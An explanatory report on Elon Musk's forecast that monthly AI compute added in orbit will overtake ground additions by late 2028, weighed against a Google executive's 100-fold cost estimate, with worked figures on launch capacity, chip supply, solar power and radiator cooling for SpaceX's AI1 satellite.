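# Will more AI computing be added in orbit than on Earth by late 2028? Elon Musk's forecast and Google's cost objection

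## The forecast, the cost figure and the background to both

An orbital data center is a satellite, or a fleet of satellites, that carries AI chips and powers them with its own solar panels. Only a few small test craft exist so far, and nearly all AI computing takes place in large buildings on the ground. Elon Musk, the chief executive of the rocket company SpaceX, expects that within about two years more new AI computing will be added in orbit than on Earth. Amanda Peterson Corio, Google's head of data center energy, has said that a data center in space costs up to 100 times as much as one on Earth. Both could be right, since people sometimes build very expensive things in large numbers, but if Corio's figure is anywhere near right for 2028, it is hard to see who would pay for what Musk expects.

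Musk posted his forecast on the social network X on Saturday 31 October 2026. *全球首富马斯克预言：2029年太空AI算力将远超地面算力* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家, was online by 15:37 China time that day. Musk was replying to Shaun Maguire, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, who had estimated that SpaceX's revenue could pass $700 billion in 2028. *“太空AI时代”很快到来？* (2026), a report on the finance portal 东方财富网 (Eastmoney), carries the post in Chinese. Translated back into English, which preserves the sense but not the exact words, the post says that the monthly deployment of orbital compute will probably exceed that of ground compute around the end of 2028 and will greatly exceed it in 2029, and that ground compute is trivial beside orbital compute. ("Compute" is the industry's word for the capacity of AI chips to do calculations.) TechRadar's *Just a moonshot?*, published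 on 8 November, also includes the word "probably". The remark about triviality is far from true of 2026, so Musk presumably meant what each kind of compute could eventually become. The dated part of the forecast concerns only the compute added each month, not all the compute in operation.

Corio made the remark at the WTF Summit, a conference held in Napa Valley, California, by the technology news outlet The Information. The Information's *Google Energy Chief*, the first report of the remark, was online by 1 November and dates it only to "this week". That suggests the last week of October, and since Musk posted on a Saturday, Corio probably spoke first. The report quotes her advice directly, "Let's explore all the terrestrial options before we go extraterrestrial", but paraphrases the 100-fold figure, which is an upper limit ("up to") rather than a typical figure. By 2 November the figure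 had spread internationally. Free Press Journal's *Space-Based Data Centres Could Cost Up To 100 Times More* (2026) repeated it for Indian readers in much the same form, while 财联社's *谷歌：把计算硬件送入轨道的发射成本“极其高昂”* (2026), a Chinese wire item, applied the multiple to launch costs alone.

The press, and then investors, paired the two statements. TechRadar put Corio's figure and Musk's date in one article and quoted the short seller Jim Chanos, who said the gap between her view and that of SpaceX's management should give pause to anyone modeling the business. No report so far shows Corio answering Musk. She was advising the industry at large and did not dispute any date in her reported remarks. Musk gave no cost in his post.

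### Data centers, gigawatts and sunlight

An AI data center is a building, or a campus of buildings, full of computers that train AI models and answer users' requests. The chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, which fans, chillers or water must carry away. *Why Silicon Valley is betting big on data centres in space* (O'Callaghan, 2026) reports that a single site can draw hundreds of megawatts, and that data centers of all kinds used 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity. That is an average draw of about 47 gigawatts.

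A gigawatt is a billion watts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Builders measure data centers in gigawatts because the power supply limits how many chips can run at once, and because chips of different makes and ages are hard to compare by number. Hyperion, which Meta is building in Louisiana and plans to finish in 2028, will draw five gigawatts, about a tenth of that 2024 world average. The measure is imprecise because newer chips do more calculations per watt than older ones, but both sides of the argument about orbit use it.

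Low Earth orbit is the region up to about 2,000 kilometers above the ground, where a satellite circles the planet in an hour and a half to a little over two hours. On most such orbits, the satellite passes through the Earth's shadow on every lap and runs on batteries until it comes out. A sun-synchronous orbit can avoid nearly all of this time in shadow. It passes close to the poles, tilted so that the pull of the Earth's equatorial bulge turns the plane of the orbit by about one degree a day. The Earth travels around the Sun at the same rate, so the plane keeps the same angle to the Sun all year. If the plane also follows the line between day and night, the satellite's panels are in sunlight almost all the time, with short eclipses during one season at the lower altitudes.

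Sunlight in space delivers about 1,361 watts per square meter, according to IT之家, or 1.36 times the roughly 1,000 that reaches the ground at noon under a clear sky. Night, cloud and a low sun cut the average output of a panel on the ground to about a quarter of its peak, while a panel on a dawn-dusk orbit stays close to its peak all the time. The panel in orbit therefore produces about 5.4 times as much energy (1.36 divided by 0.25). SpaceX's finance chief, Brett Johnsen, also gave a figure of about five times in an interview before the company's stock market listing, according to 张's account in *IPO前夜，SpaceX CFO详解“五位一体超级闭环”*.

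On his podcast, Dwarkesh Patel objected to Musk that energy makes up only 10 to 15 percent of the cost of owning and running a data center, which limits how much cheap sunlight can save. Most of the rest goes on processors, which are harder to service in orbit and lose their value sooner there. According to R&D World, Musk replied that electricity output outside China is roughly flat while chip output keeps climbing. The case for orbit therefore depends mainly on whether builders can get power on the ground at all, and less on its price. Cooling is also difficult in orbit, even though space is cold, because a vacuum carries no heat away. A satellite has to radiate all its heat from large panels, which also have to be launched.

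### SpaceX and Google

SpaceX launches more rockets than any other company and runs Starlink, a satellite internet service with more than 10 million users. In February 2026 it merged with xAI, Musk's AI company. Fortune (2026) reported that the purpose of the merger was to pursue orbital data centers, and that SpaceX had filed plans with the Federal Communications Commission, the US regulator, for a network of about a million satellites. SpaceX sold shares to the public on 11 June, and trading opened the next day (Phillips, 2026, *Elon Musk Just Warned SpaceX Revenue 'Will Drop' If Compute Gets Cheap*). It already sells a large amount of computing power from data centers on Earth. By November more than half its revenue came from renting AI computing power to Google and to the AI company Anthropic (Udinmwen, 2026, *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*).

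Starmind is SpaceX's name for the orbital network, and AI1 is its first satellite design. SpaceX's *STARMIND* page lists a wingspan of 70 meters for the AI1 and a computing payload that draws 120 kilowatts on average and 150 at peak. The satellite would fly in a sun-synchronous orbit, run AI models on board and send the results by laser to Starlink satellites, which would pass them to the ground. The Decoder's *SpaceX wants to put data centers in orbit* compares one AI1 to a single rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips; a hall on Earth may hold thousands of racks. The article also notes that chips on separate satellites cannot work together as closely as chips in one building, which for now rules out complex AI training. Such a fleet would be better suited to answering requests with models already trained on Earth.

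Google's effort is much smaller and openly experimental. Project Suncatcher, which the company calls a "moonshot", aims to run Google's own AI chips, known as TPUs, on satellites. According to an NPR report carried by the radio station WYSU (2026) in April, the satellites would fly in very tight clusters to shorten the time signals take between them. Google built the first test satellite with the satellite operator Planet, and it went up on a SpaceX rocket on 1 October. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Google is taking the data center race off-planet*, reports that the experiments will last a year. The satellite carries four TPUs but generates only about one kilowatt, enough to run one chip at a time for some 20 minutes. TechRadar notes that a one-gigawatt campus on the ground draws about a million times as much. Google has run Gemma 4, one of its smaller AI models, on the satellite and had it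 write a haiku.

Corio works in a different part of Google from the Suncatcher team, finding electricity for data centers on the ground, and her remark is not a sign that Google has given up on Suncatcher. Other companies are also trying to put data centers in orbit. The startup Starcloud launched an Nvidia chip into orbit in November 2025, and Jeff Bezos's rocket company, Blue Origin, has proposed a network of up to 51,600 data center satellites called Project Sunrise.

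### The forecast as a chain of premises

Musk expects that, around the end of 2028, the computing capacity brought online in orbit each month will overtake the capacity brought online on the ground. Working satellites, rockets, chips and money each limit how much can be added in orbit, and the tightest limit determines the total, so spare rockets are no help if there are no chips to put on them. The forecast therefore rests on five premises: the satellites work, SpaceX or somebody else can launch enough of them, enough chips exist, the cost is bearable, and building on the ground falls behind.

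The five premises are less likely to hold together than any one of them is to hold alone. If each had an 80 percent chance, independently of the others, all five would hold only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The 80 percent figure is only illustrative, and the premises are plainly not independent. In the interview that 张 reports, Johnsen described SpaceX's businesses as interlocking. Starship, the large rocket that SpaceX has designed to be fully reusable, launches bigger Starlink satellites; income from Starlink helps to pay for orbital compute; and Terafab, a chip plant that SpaceX is planning with Tesla and Intel, would secure the processors. Several premises therefore become more likely together if Starship does well, and fail together if it does badly.

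Google and Starcloud have both run AI models in orbit, which gives some small-scale support to the premise that the satellites work. But an AI1 would draw about 120 times the power of Google's test satellite and would have to run for years with no technician at hand. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, lists among the unsolved problems how servers in orbit will recover from faults that now need a person to fix them. In May, SpaceX told investors in the filing for its stock market listing that its orbital data centers depended on "unproven technologies, or technologies that do not exist", and R&D World quotes it as adding that they "may not achieve commercial viability". The filing shows that the company was unwilling to promise investors what Musk forecasts on X. It doesn't prove that SpaceX's engineers have doubts, because such filings routinely list every risk the lawyers can identify.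 The timetable is also tight, since SpaceX's target for mass production is the end of 2027, a year before the forecast crossing.

Launch capacity looks like the hardest premise to meet on time. In February Fortune (2026) reported Musk's own figure for the scale he has in mind, about 10,000 launches a year, against the record 165 that SpaceX achieved in 2025. Musk thought that 20 to 30 Starships could manage it. Each of them would then have to fly 330 to 500 times a year, or about once a day. The crossing in 2028 may need far fewer launches than that, depending on how much compute people are adding on the ground by then, but it would still need a rocket that flies routinely. There is little to fall back on if Starship is late, because the path to cheap orbital compute probably runs through SpaceX alone, as the research group Forethought observes in Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers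 in Space?*

Chips are the one input for which orbit and ground compete directly, since a processor launched on a satellite can't go to a data center on Earth. If Musk meant the whole world's ground compute, his forecast implies that by about the end of 2028, more than half of all new AI chips, measured by the power they draw, will be going into orbit. Johnsen said the basic reason for Terafab was worry about supply, since Nvidia's chips and Google's TPUs are both made by the same Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC.

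Corio's figure is relevant to the premise about cost. WYSU reported that launching a kilogram into orbit can currently cost around $1,000, and that Google believes the price must fall to $200 before data centers in space begin to make sense. SemiAnalysis says radiators and solar arrays must also become considerably cheaper. The cost a company will accept depends on its alternatives. One that cannot get power for its chips on the ground might pay two or three times the usual price to run them in orbit, but it is difficult to imagine it paying a hundred times the usual price, however severe the shortage.

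The forecast could come true even during a building boom on Earth, if computing were added faster still in orbit. But Musk relies heavily on the premise that building on the ground will fall behind. On 14 August he wrote that orbital compute would be the only way to scale AI, probably at some point in 2029, and Benzinga's *Elon Musk Says AI Could Hit Earth's Power Wall in 2029* (2026) quotes his reason: "power availability & permitting problems on land". Corio agrees about permitting, but she told the summit that the United States has enough power. She said the real bottlenecks are permits and the studies a large user must wait for before connecting to the grid. This disagreement matters for the forecast's timing, because governments can loosen or tighten their rules within months, while a shortage of power plants would take years to fix.

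## What "exceed" means: monthly additions, totals and whose computers are counted

Musk did not say whether he was measuring monthly additions in calculations or in watts, or whether "ground" meant every AI data center in the world or only SpaceX's. The computing power that would have to be added in orbit each month by the end of 2028 could be less than one gigawatt if he meant only SpaceX's data centers, or as much as 17 gigawatts if he meant the world's.

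### Additions and totals

Orbit could add more compute than the ground every month for years and still hold much less in total, because the ground had a long head start. The table below uses invented round numbers. The ground begins 2029 with 200 gigawatts in operation and gains 10 a month. Orbit begins with 10 gigawatts and gains 12 a month in 2029, 14 a month in 2030, and so on. The totals don't subtract old chips that owners switch off.

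| Year | Ground adds per month (GW) | Orbit adds per month (GW) | Ground total at year end (GW) | Orbit total at year end (GW) | Orbit's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 10 | 12 | 320 | 154 | 32% |
| 2030 | 10 | 14 | 440 | 322 | 42% |
| 2031 | 10 | 16 | 560 | 514 | 48% |
| 2032 | 10 | 18 | 680 | 730 | 52% |

In this scenario, orbit adds more AI computing than the ground every month from January 2029, but most of the total stays on the ground until 2032. The time orbit needs to catch up is the gap between the totals divided by its monthly lead. The gap starts at 190 gigawatts, so closing it would take almost eight years at a constant lead of two gigawatts a month, or nine and a half months at a lead of 20. The timing therefore depends heavily on the other half of Musk's post, in which he predicts that orbital additions will "greatly" exceed those on the ground in 2029.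 If "greatly" means three times as much, orbit would hold most of the world's AI compute before the end of that year.

Musk has also made a stronger forecast. *To Boldly Go* (Nishball, Myana and Holbrook, 2026) quotes him as predicting in February 2026 that within five years SpaceX would put more AI into space every year than the cumulative total on Earth, at "a few hundred gigawatts per year". Even in the last row of the table, orbital additions fall far short of that, at 216 gigawatts in the year against a ground total of 680. The two forecasts are compatible because the February one runs to early 2031, more than two years after the end of 2028, but the October one could come true while the February one was still far from being met.

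### Calculations and watts

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, measures computing power in "H100-equivalents". Its *AI Chip Sales* calculates these by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. One of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100s.

The growth rate depends on the unit. Josh You, in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, found that the chip company Broadcom shipped about 65 percent more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but the combined computing power of those shipments doubled because the newer chips are more powerful. Jason Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

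For monthly additions, counting calculations instead of watts probably shifts the crossing by months, not years, because in late 2028 both sides will mostly be installing recent chips. Suppose the satellites' chips do one and a half times as many calculations per watt as the average chip going into service on the ground. Orbital additions would then match ground additions in calculations with only two-thirds as many watts. If orbital additions are doubling every six months relative to those on the ground, that happens about three and a half months before the crossing in watts. The order could be reversed if chips that tolerate heat and radiation turn out to do fewer calculations per watt than the best ones on Earth. For installed totals, the two counts differ more because the ground total includes years of older, less efficient hardware.

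Power figures also differ in what they include. In its quarterly filing, SpaceX measures its AI business in "nameplate compute draw". Heffernan (2026) explains in *SpaceX*, an article for investors, that this is the number of chips installed times the power each one draws. Epoch AI multiplies the chips' rated power by 2.5 to cover servers, networking, cooling and the rest of the building, so a "gigawatt" of chips may mean 2.5 gigawatts of data center. The 120 kilowatts that SpaceX gives for an AI1 satellite cover only the computing payload, so a strict comparison would subtract perhaps a fifth from the ground figures for cooling and other building loads. That adjustment is small compared with the other uncertainties, and the world figures below are for whole sites.

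### The bar for the whole world

Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip sold through 2025 at full power would take about 30 gigawatts, roughly the peak demand of New York State. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* gives a lower figure of "over 10 gigawatts" for the chips in Epoch AI's database in January 2026. The two figures roughly agree if the lower one covers only the chips, since 30 divided by 2.5 is 12. Elsewhere Epoch AI estimates that a data center draws roughly twice as much power as its chips, which would make the total through 2025 about 24 gigawatts.

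The monthly rate for mid-2026 depends on that total and how fast it was growing. Li's figure of 2.6-fold a year is the most recent for computing power. It is slower than the average of 3.3-fold a year since 2022 reported in Luke Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. If watts grew as fast as calculations, 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025 would have become 48 by mid-2026 (30 × √2.6). A total that multiplies by *g* every year grows at any moment by ln *g* times its own size per year, so the world would have been adding 48 × 0.96 = 46 gigawatts a year, or a little under four a month. If the total was instead 24 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and new chips improve by 40 percent a year in calculations per watt, which is close to the long-run trend, then watts grow only 1.86-fold a year and the additions come to 1.7 gigawatts a month. A fair range for mid-2026 is two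 to four gigawatts a month.

*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, by Josh You, finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that pace holds for the 30 months from the second quarter of 2026 to the last quarter of 2028, the computing power sold per quarter will grow about tenfold (2^(30/9) ≈ 10.1).

Tenfold growth in calculations can't mean tenfold growth in watts, because monthly additions would then rise from four gigawatts to 40. That is 480 gigawatts a year, about the average electricity demand of the entire United States. If chips keep gaining 40 percent a year in calculations per watt, they will do 2.3 times as many per watt after the thirty months, so watts will grow 4.3-fold. The low case below also assumes that sales growth slows to a doubling every twelve months. There is some reason to expect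 this, because Epoch AI notes signs of a further slowdown since 2024, though they are not statistically significant and may reflect only a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| World additions per month, mid-2026 | 2 GW | 4 GW |
| Computing power sold doubles every | 12 months | 9 months |
| Growth in calculations to late 2028 | 5.7-fold | 10-fold |
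| Growth in watts, after gains in efficiency | 2.4-fold | 4.3-fold |
| World additions per month, late 2028 | 5 GW | 17 GW |

These figures cover all AI chips sold, including any that SpaceX buys for satellites. If orbit and ground share that supply, orbit needs just over half of it, or 2.5 to 8.5 gigawatts a month. Orbit would need the full 5 to 17 only if the satellites' chips were added to the trend and didn't reduce the number available on the ground. SpaceX's planned chip plant, Terafab, would be the obvious source of extra chips, but Heffernan, relying on a report in Tom's Hardware, expects volume production there to start in mid-2030. The lower range is therefore more realistic for late 2028.

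The estimate of ground additions that orbit would have to exceed is still rough. Epoch AI's intervals for chip sales mostly extend about a factor of 1.5 above and below the central estimate. The group counts chips when suppliers deliver them, but some then sit for months until a building with power is ready. If the average wait were three months, ground additions in late 2028 would be about an eighth lower in the high case. Local refusals to allow new data centers would lower them further. A reader might also count only ground computing in the United States. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone there, so this would lower the figure by a little over a quarter.

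### The bar for SpaceX alone

Musk was responding to a model by Shaun Maguire of Sequoia that covers only SpaceX. It projects the company's revenue rising from $51.5 billion in 2026 to $274 billion in 2027 and $731 billion in 2028. According to 东方财富网, the model has SpaceX's ground compute growing from one gigawatt in early 2026 to 21 at the end of 2028, with each gigawatt bringing in about $40 billion a year. Current rents are similar. Heffernan reports that Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for a site of slightly more than 300 megawatts, or just under $50 billion a year per gigawatt. The model assumes that customers will keep paying such rates when SpaceX has about twenty times as much compute to rent out.

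Maguire projects that SpaceX will spend $369 billion on capital equipment in 2028 and earn $536 billion before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization. He expects free cash flow to turn positive only in the middle of that year. He warned that political obstacles and supply chains make these projections very uncertain. He is also not a neutral forecaster, because his firm, Sequoia, owns a large stake in SpaceX. Musk thought the projections might be too low.

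Musk had forecast SpaceX's computing capacity on the ground eleven days earlier, on the company's earnings call of 20 October. According to the Chinese translation of the call in 金融界's *SpaceX(SPCX.US)Q3电话会* (2026), he was fairly confident that SpaceX would add 10 gigawatts of compute in 2027 to the 2.5 to 3 he expected by the end of 2026, and would be surprised if the total at the end of 2027 was less than 13. EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX Could Add About 10 Gigawatts of Ground AI Capacity* (2026) confirms that he meant computing on land. Ten gigawatts a year is 0.83 a month. He also planned to install 20 gigawatts of power and cooling during 2027, so that neither would hold up the chips, and saw a small but real chance that SpaceX's compute would pass 20 gigawatts that year.

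These plans had grown quickly. Fortune (2026) reported that on the August call, 20 gigawatts was a "tentative target" for SpaceX's total power and cooling by the end of 2027, and that Musk thought about 15 was more likely after delays. According to Heffernan, Musk then expected compute to be closer to 10 gigawatts than to five by that date.

SpaceX has never added computing nearly as fast as it plans to in 2027. Its nameplate draw rose from 0.4 gigawatts in June 2025 to 1.4 in June 2026, or 0.08 a month, a tenth of the planned rate. The chip deliveries Musk expects also fall short of the plan. On the October call, he said he expected about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips a month for the rest of 2026 and the same number of chips a month in 2027, mostly Rubin. Each GB300 draws about two kilowatts, including its share of the server, so a month's deliveries draw 0.4 gigawatts. Even if each Rubin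 chip draws three kilowatts, a year's deliveries would draw 7.2 gigawatts, less than the 10 gigawatts planned.

Money also limits the plan. Kyle Reidhead, who runs the investment newsletter Milk Road, projected that SpaceX would spend $470 billion on capital equipment over five quarters and take on about $150 billion of debt. SpaceX's guidance for the last quarter of 2026 is $35 billion to $40 billion, so Reidhead's total implies an average of nearly $110 billion a quarter during 2027. Musk replied that people severely underestimate how efficiently SpaceX uses capital.

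How much computing SpaceX must add in orbit each month to exceed its additions on the ground in late 2028 depends on how much of this happens. If the company reaches 13 gigawatts at the end of 2027 and Maguire's 21 a year later, it adds eight gigawatts on the ground in 2028, or 0.67 a month. If it holds the pace planned for 2027, it adds 0.83 a month, and if it doubles that pace, about 1.7. NextBigFuture's blog post *Morgan Stanley Agrees SpaceX Can Deploy 8 Gigawatts of AI Data Center* gives a much lower outside estimate, saying that the bank expects SpaceX to have eight gigawatts by 2028, very little of it in space. From three gigawatts at the end of 2026, that is about 0.2 a month. On the company reading, then, Musk's forecast gets easier to fulfill the less SpaceX builds on the ground, and it could come true because construction there had stalled.

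### Which reading Musk meant

The context favors reading Musk's forecast as being about SpaceX's computers alone. Maguire's model seems to include almost no orbital income. If SpaceX's ground capacity averages 17 gigawatts over 2028, halfway between 13 and 21, it would earn $680 billion at his rate, leaving about $50 billion in the model for rockets, Starlink and everything else. Musk's reply makes good sense as pointing out an omission, that SpaceX's orbital compute would soon grow faster than the ground compute in the model.

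Musk's wording suggests that he meant all computing on the ground, whoever owns it. He named no owner for either orbital or ground compute, and he has made the global comparison before. According to Fortune, he said in February that SpaceX might launch more AI than "the cumulative amount on earth of everything else combined". TechRadar took the October post to mean that the compute SpaceX deploys in orbit each month will overtake terrestrial compute, and did not suggest that the terrestrial compute would be SpaceX's own.

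The two readings would be close if SpaceX came to dominate building on the ground. Musk said on the October call that SpaceX might at some stage install power and cooling faster than all other companies combined. It would then account for more than half of ground additions, and the threshold for the world would be less than twice the threshold for SpaceX alone. But the 2027 plan doesn't bring SpaceX close to that. On the assumptions used above, the world adds roughly three to seven gigawatts a month in the middle of 2027, and SpaceX adds 0.83 gigawatts a month, between an eighth and a third of the total.

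The world reading is better for judging the forecast because it fits Musk's words, and only that reading has consequences for people who do not own SpaceX shares. If orbital additions exceed SpaceX's additions on Earth but not the world's, the company reading is still a fair defense, because Musk was talking about SpaceX's revenue.

### What would settle it

A single month is too short for a fair test, because a large data center can switch on hundreds of megawatts at once and a batch of satellites may wait weeks between launch and first use. The monthly average for October to December 2028 is fairer, and it matches the quarterly figures that SpaceX and Epoch AI publish. Since Musk wrote "around" the end of 2028, his forecast should also count as a success if additions in orbit first exceed those on Earth in the first quarter of 2029. He also wrote "probably", so a miss would not show that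 the odds he gave were unreasonable.

| What orbit has to exceed | Orbital additions needed per month, late 2028 | The forecast is right if | The forecast is wrong if |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX's own ground additions | About 0.7 to 0.8 GW (0.2 if its ground plans fail, 1.7 if its pace doubles) | SpaceX starts up more compute in orbit than on the ground | Its ground compute still grows by more |
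| The world's ground additions, with one chip supply for both | 2.5 to 8.5 GW | More than half of the new AI compute starts work in orbit | Less than half does |
| The world's ground additions, with extra chips for orbit | 5 to 17 GW | Orbit adds more than a ground industry that has stayed on trend | The ground still adds more |

The low and high cases imply that about 130 to 320 gigawatts will be operating worldwide by the end of 2028. That is far more than orbit could match by then, so the installed total is not a useful test of the forecast. SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said on the October call that the first Starmind satellites would launch in 2027.

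The company reading will be fairly easy to check if SpaceX keeps reporting its nameplate draw. The increase from September to December 2028, minus any satellites included in it, would give the company's additions on Earth. These can be compared with the number of new working satellites multiplied by the power of each. At 120 kilowatts per AI1, adding 0.83 gigawatts a month would take about 6,900 satellites, which outside observers would be very unlikely to miss.

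The worldwide reading is harder to check, because Epoch AI's estimates of chip sales have wide margins of error and do not separate chips sent to orbit from those that stay on Earth. Observers would have to subtract the orbital chips themselves, and a narrow lead for either side would prove little. A clear failure would be easier to recognize. If less than about one gigawatt a month is being added in orbit at the end of 2028, Musk's forecast is wrong worldwide unless additions on the ground have fallen below their mid-2026 rate. If orbital additions are between roughly 0.8 and 2.5 gigawatts a month, his forecast would probably be right for his own company but not worldwide.

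## Power, cooling and radiation: what an AI satellite has to do

Each satellite that counts toward Musk's forecast must generate its own electricity, shed the heat from its chips and run for years without repairs. SpaceX has released enough figures about the AI1 to check its power and cooling with fairly simple physics, and both look achievable. Reliability is harder to judge because the evidence from orbit comes from two small satellites, the older launched only in November 2025.

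### The AI1 on paper

SpaceX showed the AI1 in a video on X in June 2026, and Quartz (2026) reported that it would stand 20 meters tall when deployed. According to BASENOR's *SpaceX Starmind AI Satellite*, Musk has since raised its peak power for computing from 150 kilowatts to 250 so that it could hold a rack of 72 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, the generation after the GB300. Musk said that chips answering requests around the clock draw about two-thirds of their peak power on average, which is why SpaceX gives both an average and a peak figure. Jin (2026), in *Каждый спутник Star Mind от Маска получит панели мощностью свыше 250 кВт*, reports an average of 160 to 210 kilowatts for the 250-kilowatt version.

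| | June 2026 design | Enlarged design |
|---|---|---|
| Solar array | 150 kW | Over 250 kW |
| Computing power, average | 120 kW | 160 to 210 kW |
| Computing power, peak | 150 kW | About 250 kW |
| Chips | About one GB300 rack | One Rubin rack (72 chips) |
| Wingspan | 70 m | Over 75 m |
| Mass implied by 70 kW per ton | About 2.1 tons | About 3.6 tons, if the ratio still holds |

The masses in the last row are estimates, because SpaceX publishes no weight, only a ratio of 70 kilowatts per ton. The table applies this ratio to peak power. Using average power instead would lower the estimate for the June design to 1.7 tons.

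Either weight is very low. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced Google's Project Suncatcher, puts a Starlink V2 Mini at 575 kilograms and about 28 kilowatts, or 49 kilowatts per ton. The AI1 would have to beat that ratio by more than 40 percent while also carrying a rack of computers and the radiators to cool it. In a data center, a GB300 rack weighs well over a ton, so SpaceX would have to strip out much of the frame and casing. The AI1 would save some weight by doing without large antennas. According to TechSpot, the SpaceX engineer Ian Dahl said this makes it simpler than a Starlink broadband satellite. Even so, the mass looks like the most optimistic number in the design, and it affects how many satellites each rocket can carry.

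### Power from sunlight

To find the area of solar panel a satellite needs, divide its power by the sunlight falling on each square meter and by the fraction of that sunlight the panel turns into electricity. For 150 kilowatts from panels that are 25 percent efficient:

150,000 ÷ (1,361 × 0.25) ≈ 441 square meters

SpaceX appears to assume less than that. BGR's *SpaceX's First-Ever Orbital Data Center Is Coming With A Powerful Payload* gives an output of 250 watts per square meter, which is 18 percent of the sunlight and would require an array of 600 square meters. If the array ran the full 70 meters, it would average between eight and nine meters deep. The lower output is realistic because gaps between the cells, wiring losses and heat reduce what a panel delivers. For existing Starlink satellites, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues assumed cells of 22 percent efficiency covering 90 percent of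 the panel, or about 270 watts per square meter. The AI1 therefore needs no better solar cells than those SpaceX probably flies already.

At the same output per square meter, the enlarged design needs 1,000 square meters of solar panel per satellite, nearly ten times the 105 that Google's researchers estimate for a Starlink V2 Mini. Musk says the array will produce about 20 percent more power than the International Space Station's. SpaceX has been moving toward this size in steps. Jin lists spans of about 11 meters for the Starlink V1.5, 30 for the V2 Mini and 60 for the V3.

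Even a satellite on a dawn-dusk orbit needs some battery because it passes through short seasonal eclipses. At an altitude of about 600 kilometers, the longest eclipses last around 20 minutes per orbit. To keep computing through one at 120 kilowatts, a satellite would need 40 kilowatt-hours of storage, about as much as the battery of a small electric car. It could also pause during the eclipse and lose little computing time. The batteries in the enlarged design also help power the chips through short peaks in demand.

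### Getting rid of the heat

In a vacuum a surface can lose heat only by giving off infrared light, at a rate set by the Stefan-Boltzmann law:

*P = εσAT⁴*

Here *P* is the heat lost in watts, *A* is the surface area in square meters and *T* is the surface temperature in kelvins, which are degrees Celsius plus 273. The constant σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. The emissivity ε is the fraction of a perfect emitter's heat that the surface radiates at the same temperature, and good radiator coatings reach about 0.9. Because heat loss rises with the fourth power of temperature, a slightly hotter radiator can be considerably smaller and still shed the same heat.

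Each face of a flat radiator at 60 degrees Celsius (333 kelvins) gives off 0.9 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × 333⁴ ≈ 629 watts per square meter, so a panel that radiates from both faces sheds about 1,257 watts per square meter. The June design has to shed 120 kilowatts of heat, which requires a panel of 120,000 ÷ 1,257 ≈ 95 square meters. The table repeats the calculation for other temperatures and for the enlarged design at the top of its average range.

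| Radiator temperature | Heat shed per square meter of panel | Area for 120 kW | Area for 210 kW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 °C | 754 W | 159 m² | 279 m² |
| 40 °C | 981 W | 122 m² | 214 m² |
| 60 °C | 1,257 W | 95 m² | 167 m² |
| 80 °C | 1,587 W | 76 m² | 132 m² |

These areas are slightly too small, because a radiator also absorbs heat from its surroundings. A satellite on a dawn-dusk orbit can keep direct sunlight off its radiators by holding them edge-on to the Sun, but heat from the Earth is harder to avoid. The Earth emits an average of about 240 watts of infrared per square meter, and a radiator in low orbit would absorb roughly 100 to 180 watts per square meter of panel, depending on which way it faced. That raises the area needed to radiate 120 kilowatts at 60 degrees to between 104 and 111 square meters.

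TechSpot reports that the June design has up to 110 square meters of radiator, almost exactly what the calculation requires. The figure must refer to panels that radiate from both sides, because if it counted each face separately, the radiators would have to run at about 115 degrees, hotter than the chips could tolerate. At the full 150 kilowatts, the two-sided panels would warm to about 75 degrees, which is probably acceptable for short bursts. The enlarged design will need more radiator, perhaps 170 to 200 square meters, unless SpaceX lets the radiators run hotter.

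SpaceX's STARMIND page presents cooling as an advantage of orbit. It says that heat "radiates freely" into space, and that doing without chillers and fans cuts the power spent on cooling by an order of magnitude. The claim about electricity is plausible. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite data centers on the ground where cooling and other overheads add 9 to 40 percent to the power the computers use. A pump that pushes liquid through a radiator should add only a few percent. But cooling in orbit adds weight to the satellite. *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite* (Rojas, 2026) cites Travis Beals, who leads Suncatcher, as saying that the radiators are among the heaviest parts of Google's test satellite.

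Skeptics claim the opposite, that heat rules out orbital data centers or at least limits them more than rockets do. Forrester's *SpaceX’s Million‑Satellite Ambition* argues that radiators for megawatt loads would be vastly larger than anything on today's satellites, so heat could become the main constraint. That may well be true of a single giant spacecraft, but SpaceX plans to divide the load among many satellites. Each kilowatt needs 0.8 to 0.9 square meters of radiator and about four square meters of solar panel, however many satellites there are. Anyone who can build and launch the panels can probably manage the radiators, which need less than a quarter of the panels' area.

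Cooling chips in orbit is possible in principle. If the chips were spread evenly across the back of a solar panel, the panel would absorb about 90 percent of the sunlight, or 1,225 watts per square meter. All of that would become heat, including the part that passes through the chips as electricity. By the Stefan-Boltzmann law, a panel radiating that much from its two faces settles at about 58 degrees Celsius, or a few degrees more with the Earth's infrared added. Chips can run on a surface at that temperature. Separate radiators become necessary because builders pack the chips tightly together, which concentrates the heat.

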